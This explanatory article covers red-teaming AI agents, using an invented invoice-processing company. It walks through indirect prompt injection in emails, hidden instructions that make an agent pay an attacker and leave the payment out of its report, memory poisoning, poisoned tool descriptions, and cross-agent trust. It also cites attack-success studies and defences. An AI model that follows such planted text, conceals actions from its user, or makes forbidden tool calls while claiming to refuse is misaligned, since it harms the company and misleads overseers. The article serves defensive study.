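# Agentic AI red teaming: tool-call injection, memory poisoning and cross-agent trust

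## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to red-team them?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Besides answering questions about an invoice, as a chatbot can, an agent can find the invoice in a mailbox, look up the supplier and make the payment. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, much as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Agentic AI red teaming applies this to agents and their surroundings, including the software they operate, the notes they keep and the other agents they work with. Most of the attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text.

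### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and the model generates new tokens in response. These form either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something such as read a file or make a payment. If the model makes a tool call, the software executes it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request can take hundreds of rounds.

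All the information the model has about the task is in that prompt. The prompt's maximum length is called the context window, and when a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Until then, each prompt contains the full previous one, so text that a tool returned in the third round is still present in the thirtieth, alongside the user's request, and can still influence what the model does.

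### Memory, tools and other agents

The context window does not outlast the session, so developers give agents a long-term memory, a store outside the model where the agent saves notes, summaries or records. The software later copies entries from this store back into the prompt. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an industry drive to adapt agents through memory instead of further training the model. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the top-ten list of agent risks at the security project OWASP, warns that this moves risks once confined to a controlled training process into systems already in use.

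The common standard for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Architecture overview* describes how an application connects to one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools. Each server supplies a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The application merges these lists into one registry for the model. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. The model therefore reads descriptions written by whoever runs each server. In July 2026, the project behind the standard counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

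In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and communicate through messages, files or shared memory. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, splits up the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. Agents from different companies can communicate using Agent2Agent (A2A), a messaging standard that Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it, and other agents then send it messages and tasks. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) distinguish this kind of delegation from tool use by who controls the work. A tool has a described input and output, whereas a remote agent decides how to do the job, may consult private information, and need not show the client any of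 it.

Consider an invented company that handles supplier invoices with four agents.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Incoming email and attachments | Search the mailbox, draft replies |
| Records agent | The supplier database and its own notes from earlier sessions | Change supplier details, write notes |
| Payment agent | Requests from the orchestrator | Send money from the company's account |
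| Orchestrator | Requests from staff and results from the other three | Assign work to the other three |

On an ordinary day a supplier emails an invoice. The mail agent extracts the name, the amount and the bank account, and the orchestrator passes these to the records agent, which compares them with the supplier's entry. If they match, the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay, and no employee opens the email.

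### One stream of text

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A database that uses parameterised queries treats whatever a visitor types into a web form as a value, never as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) draws a comparison with the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The problem ended in the 1980s, after a redesign moved the signals to a separate channel.

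Language models have no such second channel. The developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages, tool results and the model's own earlier output all enter the context window as one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that this weakness may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases.

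Developers label each passage in the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give some of these roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then labelled a whole conversation as user text, the classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. This result comes from a single open model, but the same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

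The labels are not useless, however. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, which gave way in 26% of attempts. Models often do resist. What they lack is a mechanism that makes them resist every time, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can supply one. Their argument concerns provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what has handled it. Suppose a detector sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

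P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.9 even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. Errors vanish only if the two sets never overlap.

For single words the overlap is certain, since "the" enters the network as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap persists deeper in the network, where each word's representation also reflects its context. If that assumption holds, the result rules out a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often a well-trained model will fail. It also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation elsewhere, for instance by having a program outside the model authorise tool calls.

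Some researchers are trying to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of data so that, from the first processing step, it differs from the representation of instructions. The altered models separated the two better even without special safety training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and delimiters in the prompt are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect boundary would not prevent every attack, because false data can do harm without containing any instructions. An invoice might list a fraudster's account number, for example.

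### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system treats text from a less trusted source as if it had the authority of a more trusted one. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, which Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures calls XPIA, the attacker places it in content that an agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

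The idea of indirect injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which tested attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock assistants built for the study with access to search, email, an address book and a simple memory. Hidden text on a web page could steer Bing Chat, and its filters let through requests from a page that they blocked when a user typed them. A mock email assistant forwarded the hostile text to the user's contacts, so the text spread like a computer worm. In the memory test, the assistant stored part of the attack, behaved normally after a reset, and fell back under the attacker's control when the user asked it to recall the earlier conversation. The attack on Copilot was much weaker and lost most of its effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations, in which the mock assistants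 worked with prepared content, show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

What an attacker gains depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The standard concept here is the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for optional output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for each task. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write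 to it, so that users could hand over only rights they already had.

An agent is in the compiler's position, but it also cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and recommends using conventional software to limit what they can do. The post includes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. At the invoice company, this would prevent an agent processing a stranger's email from using the bank account. It would also interfere with the agents' work, since every invoice comes from an outsider and the company wants its agents to act on them.

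### Three ways into the invoice company

An attacker's easiest way in is through the tools. When the mail agent searches the mailbox, the results include emails from strangers, and text in one of them may change which tool calls the agent makes next, an attack called tool-call injection. The company may also have installed an outside supplier's tool for reading scanned invoices. In tool definition poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in such a tool's description, which the agent reads before it opens any invoices.

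An attacker can also work more slowly, through the agent's memory. Suppose the records agent saves a note that a supplier has changed banks, based only on a forged email. Weeks later the agent retrieves the note from its own records, with nothing to show where the claim came from. This is memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that shapes its behaviour in later sessions. Having an employee approve each payment may not help much. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant whose check is influenced by a poisoned memory entry, so it declares a supplier payment safe and a finance officer approves the fraud.

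Messages between agents are another route for an attack. The payment agent never sees the email, but it acts on the orchestrator's requests because it is designed to carry them out. This reliance of one agent on another's messages, claimed identity or claimed permissions is called cross-agent trust. It lets a stranger's text reach the payment agent as an instruction from the orchestrator. The routes can also combine, as when an email produces a false note that leads to a payment request.

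### What a red team measures

A red team begins with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and know, and what they want. For the invoice company, the attacker might be an outsider who can send email but has no login, and who wants one payment sent to their own account. The red team would need a different threat model for a dishonest tool supplier, and a system that withstands the outsider may still be vulnerable to the supplier.

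The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how a study defines that goal. If testers send the invoice company 100 forged invoices, 40 might get the mail agent to pass on a false claim, 10 might change a supplier's record and 3 might end in a payment. The attack success rate is then 40%, 10% or 3%, depending on which outcome counts as success. Published studies also define success differently. In their web-page test, Ye and colleagues counted a success only when the agent had uploaded the secret file to an outside server. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, count a forbidden tool call as a failure of the model even when a policy program blocks it, because they want to know what models attempt.

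Test results also depend on whether the attacker can respond to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after learning about the defence, as a determined criminal would. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work in which human red-teamers and adaptive attacks approached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests. They infer that many models have memorised what known attacks look like, which would explain why a fixed set of old attacks makes them seem more secure than they are.

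Most safety testing of language models has examined what they write, but good behaviour in writing only partly carries over to actions. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools in six regulated fields and tried to persuade the models to misuse them. Every model sometimes refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times in about 4,500 adversarial runs when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation first. The mismatch was uncommon, but a test that checked only the messages would have recorded each case as a safe refusal.

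Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five smaller open models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The lowest figure was partly due to that model calling a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain some of the gap. Both studies tested users who ask for something harmful, not attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks an honest user's agent. They are still relevant to red teaming because they show that testers need to check an agent's tool calls as well as its chat replies.

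For the invoice company, that means running all four agents in a copy of the system connected to a simulated bank, sending in the forged invoice, and then inspecting the payments, the supplier records and the saved notes. The testers also have to start a new session, since a poisoned note has no effect until an agent reads it.

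## How can text in a tool's results take control of an agent?

An attacker using tool-call injection only needs to place text where an agent will read it, without stealing a password or finding a bug in the company's software. Suppose the invoice company started out with a single agent that could search the mailbox, look up suppliers and make payments, so that the whole attack takes place inside one loop.

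### From an email to a payment

An employee asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, and the agent first searches the mailbox. The search returns a dozen emails, including one from an attacker posing as the company's stationery supplier. For this step to work, the attacker must be able to write to a place the agent searches, and the email must match the search. The company could stop the attack at this step by limiting the search to addresses on its supplier list, but that would exclude new suppliers and would not help if the attacker had taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

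The software around the model then adds the search results to the prompt. The attacker's email contains an invoice and a passage, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that asks the agent to make an extra payment to another account. A person who opened the email would see only the invoice, but the model receives both as text. This step works only if the passage reaches the model intact. A filter might catch it. A stricter defence would be a conventional program that passes on only the invoice number, amount and account number from each email, provided that suppliers use a format the program can read.

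Next, the model generates another tool call. If the email were harmless, this call would search the database for the supplier's entry. The attack succeeds only if the model treats the passage as a task to perform, rather than as part of the email's content, and can work out how to perform it with its tools. Training and reminders in the system prompt make the model less likely to treat the passage as a task, but do not rule it out.

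Finally, the model requests the payment and the software executes it with the company's credentials, so the bank receives an authorised instruction and the agent has become a confused deputy. This is possible because the agent that reads strangers' emails can also spend money, and no program outside the model checks where the account number came from. If the payment software accepted only accounts already in the supplier database, it would block the transfer whatever the model requested. This check would work even if nobody recognised the attack, but an attacker could get around it by first getting a supplier's entry changed.

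The agent still has to report back to the employee. If the hidden passage also included an instruction to leave the extra payment out of the report, the employee reads that the morning's invoices are settled and has no reason to look further.

### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which participants had to both attack an AI agent and hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger Gray Swan contest, in which participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules.

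In the newer competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final message on criteria such as concealment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

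Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools through text were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen, at 3.1%, and coding agents, at 2.5%. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than the model's capability.

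These rates depend on what the competition counted. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts. Successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the final message. The most resistant models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is the relevant one for the invoice company, since the money has already been sent by the time anyone reads the final message.

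The competition favoured the attackers in other respects. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing the invoice company would have to guess what the agent was doing and what tools it had. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their external filters and disabled step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues present the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound does not cover attackers who can watch how the agent responds and follow up over several turns.

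After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the other models almost never worked on Opus, and none of those collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did. A test set built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

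### How small rates add up

An attacker who can send one email can send hundreds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and about 460 attempts give 90%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 26 attempts are enough for 90%. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test that runs agents in working software environments, locates the main danger of indirect injection in this persistence and scale, more than in the success of any single attempt.

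Real attempts, however, are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of work, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine. The average success rate is again 0.5%. But if an attacker picks one kind at random and makes 100 attempts against it, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. Further attempts barely raise that chance, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked work that cannot be exploited.

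The competition shows this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scored scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which probably explains part of the difference.

The gap is even wider for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports figures from the model's system card, Anthropic's published safety assessment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% by the eighth attempt. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

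Attempts also influence one another in ways that help the attacker, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Successes against two models rose sharply when participants discovered templates of this kind, so an attempt made after such a discovery is far more likely to succeed than earlier ones were. Chance also matters, because models do not always respond to the same text in the same way. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. A company whose agent has ignored a hostile email therefore cannot assume that it will ignore the same email next time.

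The formula is therefore a reasonable warning about small rates, but it doesn't reliably predict the risk to any one company. With an average of 0.5%, a company's workflow could be practically immune or one of the few that attackers can break repeatedly. The company has to test its own agents to find out which.

### Rates for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in that competition. Gray Swan has repeated the event, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds early in 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The 2025 competition offered $40,000 in prize money. The version relaunched in October 2026, which focuses on agents, offers $300,000, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

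The developers' own results have mostly improved. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of that card, adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new generation and 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate at 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero after 100 attempts. That test used 19 scenarios from the benchmark built from Gray Swan's earlier contest.

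In OpenAI's tests, indirect injection was much harder to resist than direct injection. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed against about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and nearly 3 in 100 indirect ones.

Independent researchers have found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by automatic checks. The average includes some old models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, so it does not describe today's most advanced models. Newer and larger models were not always safer, so an upgrade may not bring better protection. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

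Whether an injection succeeds can depend as much on the agent's setting as on its model. In tests described by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but when it used a graphical interface, attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts. A model's injection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools it had and how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

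Reflection AI, the American developer of the open-weight model Beam, published one of the most useful comparisons in November 2026. It is useful because all 11 open-weight models tested had the same tools and faced the same attack. Reflection AI adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the tool results contain planted instructions. It also tested a short policy in the system prompt that told the agent to treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user. The table shows results for seven of the models.

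| Model | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, with policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
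| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

The last two columns show performance without the policy. An attack can stop an agent from doing its job even if the attacker doesn't get what they wanted. Inkling 1T completed 83.5% of its tasks in normal conditions but only 51.2% under attack.

Each rate comes from 949 episodes, so a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The more important limitation is that the attack used one fixed template that has been public for years, so developers may have trained their models to recognise it. Beam's attack success rate was 3.1% on a fixed test. Reflection AI also commissioned a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual injections rarely worked against Beam, but a persistent search could still break it in most scenarios.

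### Training and instructing the model

Most developers' first defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in tool results. This assumes that what the model learns from known attacks carries over to attacks it has not seen. To widen the range of known attacks, OpenAI trained an automated red-teamer to search for weaknesses that the company can fix before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the project was needed because existing red-teaming methods do not scale and the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

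Training helps models resist these attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may be due to selection, since participants had found some of the attacks on the older model and none on the newer one. The competition also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection. Successful attacks on it became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, after a fixed test would have ended, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and begun to reuse it.

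Writing a policy into the prompt takes much less work than training, and it cut the success rate of Reflection AI's fixed attack on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. The policy had little effect on ordinary work, changing the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by between −5.2 and +2.0 percentage points, depending on the model. But the policy is text in the same prompt as the attack, and an attacker who knows about it can word the attack to get around it. Reflection AI limits its results to one impersonation attack and does not extend them to attackers who adapt.

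Ordinary documents are also a problem for both methods, because they contain many instructions that an agent should follow. On an invoice, a supplier may ask the customer to quote a reference number or pay by the end of the month. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would handle invoices badly, so the model has to judge which requests fit the user's task. Attackers can exploit that judgement by asking for something close to the work the agent is already doing. The competition used harmful actions of this kind, such as getting an agent to insert a security hole while it was fixing a bug.

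### Filtering what the agent reads

An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that inspects tool results before they reach the agent. It can block a suspicious email or remove part of it. The filter has no tools, so an attacker who fools it can't use it to call any. A company can also update the filter without retraining the agent's model.

The method assumes that hostile text can be recognized by its wording. This is true of a crude attack that tells the agent to disregard its user, but less true of a forged invoice. A real supplier and a criminal could both write, "We have changed banks, please use the new account below." To tell the routine notice from the fraud, a filter needs information from outside the email, such as the supplier's existing record or a phone call.

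Few published figures show how well filters hold up under sustained attack. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, an attacker allowed 200 attempts broke the model 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. This gives some idea of how much external protection helps, but the figures don't separate the effect of filters from that of any other active safeguards.

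*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, including filters, prompting methods and specially trained models, against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers were determined experts with ample computing power, and an ordinary fraudster may succeed less often.

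Filters can also flag genuine emails, which an attack success rate does not measure. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of them, a company that receives 2,000 invoices a month by email will have 20 payments a month waiting for someone to check them. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also flags more genuine emails.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A different approach accepts that the model will sometimes be fooled and restricts what can happen as a result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with serious consequences. The paper describes six designs that achieve this, but each limits what the agent can do.

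The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model matches the user's request to one action from a fixed list and never sees the result, so hostile text in the result cannot influence it. This would suit an employee who wants to open the supplier database, but it could not process an invoice.

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. An email it reads later cannot add a payment to the plan, but it can still corrupt the details of a planned payment, such as the account number, if the agent copies them from the email.

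Other patterns separate documents from each other or from the agent that acts on them. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each invoice and returns only a restricted answer, such as an amount, so one hostile invoice cannot affect how the system handles the others. The dual-model pattern uses a privileged model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by label, so it can pass them on without reading them. Context minimisation removes text from the prompt when the agent no longer needs it. For example, the system can turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before the model writes its answer, so instructions in the message cannot affect the reply.

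In the sixth pattern, code-then-execute, the model writes a program for the task and other software runs it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines the separation between two models with an updated version of Hardy's capabilities. At the invoice company, it would work roughly as follows.

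1. The employee asks the system to pay the morning's invoices. A privileged model, which sees this request but none of the emails, writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts the details, looks up each supplier and makes the payments.
2. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads each email and fills in the fields that the program requires, such as the supplier's name and the amount.
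3. A special interpreter runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it, and passes the labels on when the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The company's policy might say that an account number for a payment must come from the supplier database.

The hidden passage in the attacker's email cannot add a payment, because the model that wrote the program never read it. The passage might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, but that number would be labelled as coming from an email, and the interpreter would block the payment. Neither protection depends on how persuasive the passage is, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. This is the main difference between CaMeL and defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise an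 attack.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. Reflection AI's prompt policy usually reduced task completion by less, but it came with no guarantee. The drop comes mainly from tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance. A busy employee might reasonably tell an agent to "do whatever the accountant's email asks", but the privileged model cannot write a program for that request without the email's contents. Some companies will want agents specifically for this kind of open-ended work.

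CaMeL also requires people to write policies and update them when the business changes. An attacker can exploit a policy that is too loose, while one that is too strict makes the system ask employees for permission so often that they approve requests without reading them. The design relies on the user's request being genuine and the tools being accurately described, so hostile tool descriptions must be handled separately.

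Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar view from studying attacks. Because a few templates worked across so many scenarios and models, they recommend designs that isolate untrusted text and limit what agents can do, in addition to training. A company can combine these defences, using training and filters to reduce the number of successful attacks and tool restrictions to limit the damage from those that still succeed.

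The restrictions cannot ensure that the contents of an email are true. Suppose the invoice company installs CaMeL with the policy described above, and the attacker sends a convincing invoice for paper that nobody ordered. The quarantined model reads it correctly, the supplier exists, and the account number comes from the database. Unless the company also checks invoices against its purchase orders, the system will pay, though the money would go to the real stationery supplier and not to the attacker.

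## How can the tools themselves be hostile?

The defences against hostile emails assume that the agent's own tools are what they appear to be. But an outside supplier wrote the description of the invoice company's scanning tool, and the agent reads that description before choosing a tool. Hostile text in the description can therefore influence the agent's work even if the agent never calls the scanner.

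### What the agent reads before it starts work

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that an MCP tool's description is free text with no limits on length or content. The description is in the prompt before a user asks for anything and stays there for the whole session.

Suppose the scanner's description contains a false rule directing stationery payments to the attacker's account. An employee asks the agent to pay a stationery bill that arrived as plain text, so there is nothing to scan. The agent looks up the supplier in the company's database, then calls the company's own payment tool with the attacker's account number. The log records calls to the database and the payment tool, both of which the company trusts, and no call to the scanner. Denying the scanner access to the bank would not prevent the theft, because the agent uses its own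 access.

### Four kinds of hostile tool

In the simplest case, the description is hostile from the day the company installs the tool. The security firm Invariant Labs drew attention to this problem in April 2025, calling it "tool poisoning". According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the firm also used the term to cover "rug pulls" and "tool shadowing".

In a rug pull, a tool is harmless when the company reviews it, but its owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, later makes it hostile. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the change can take effect without the company downloading anything, because the server can send a different description the next time the software requests one.

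Tool shadowing, or cross-server override, happens when text from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. This is possible because the application puts every server's tool descriptions into the same prompt. The scanner's supplier used this method to redirect a payment made with the company's own tool. A hostile server can also offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one.

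An attacker can also publish a hostile plugin or skill in a public registry and wait for people to install it. A plugin may bundle tools, settings and code, while a skill is mainly a set of written instructions for one type of task. The marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

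These cases overlap. A plugin from a registry could work properly for months and then receive an update whose description overrides another server's tool.

### Why a malware scan finds nothing

In an ordinary software supply chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in a component that other programs use. Security software can look for that code, or for suspicious behaviour when it runs. Microsoft notes that a compromised agent component can instead change the agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions, without altering any program. If the company checked the invoice scanner for malware, it would find a working program with no malicious code.

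A hostile tool description is also less predictable than malicious code, which usually does the same thing wherever it runs. The description works only if the model follows it, so a tool that seems harmless when a company tests it with one model may become dangerous when the company switches to another.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools to build 1,348 test cases, each combining an innocent request with an extra tool whose description contained harmful instructions. An attack succeeded only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm. If the agent called the poisoned tool itself, the researchers counted the attack as a failure because it was not stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, although a company would be unlikely to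 consider them safe.

Across 20 model configurations, the attacks' average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that tried to add an action succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on their design. The difference matters to the invoice company because an attacker can divert a payment by changing only one field.

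Hostile text that works in a tool's results may fail in its description. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks from an existing test of hostile results into tool descriptions, their success rate on a small Qwen model fell to almost zero. They suggest that the model gives more weight to a result because it is the newest text in the prompt, while a description is one of many static entries. A company that has tested its agent only against hostile results therefore knows little about how it handles hostile descriptions, and the reverse is probably true.

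Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Attacks on Qwen3-32B, for example, succeeded in 58.5% of cases with step-by-step reasoning on and 23.7% with it off. They attribute this to stronger models following instructions better. But the models they tested are now old, and newer results don't fit the pattern.

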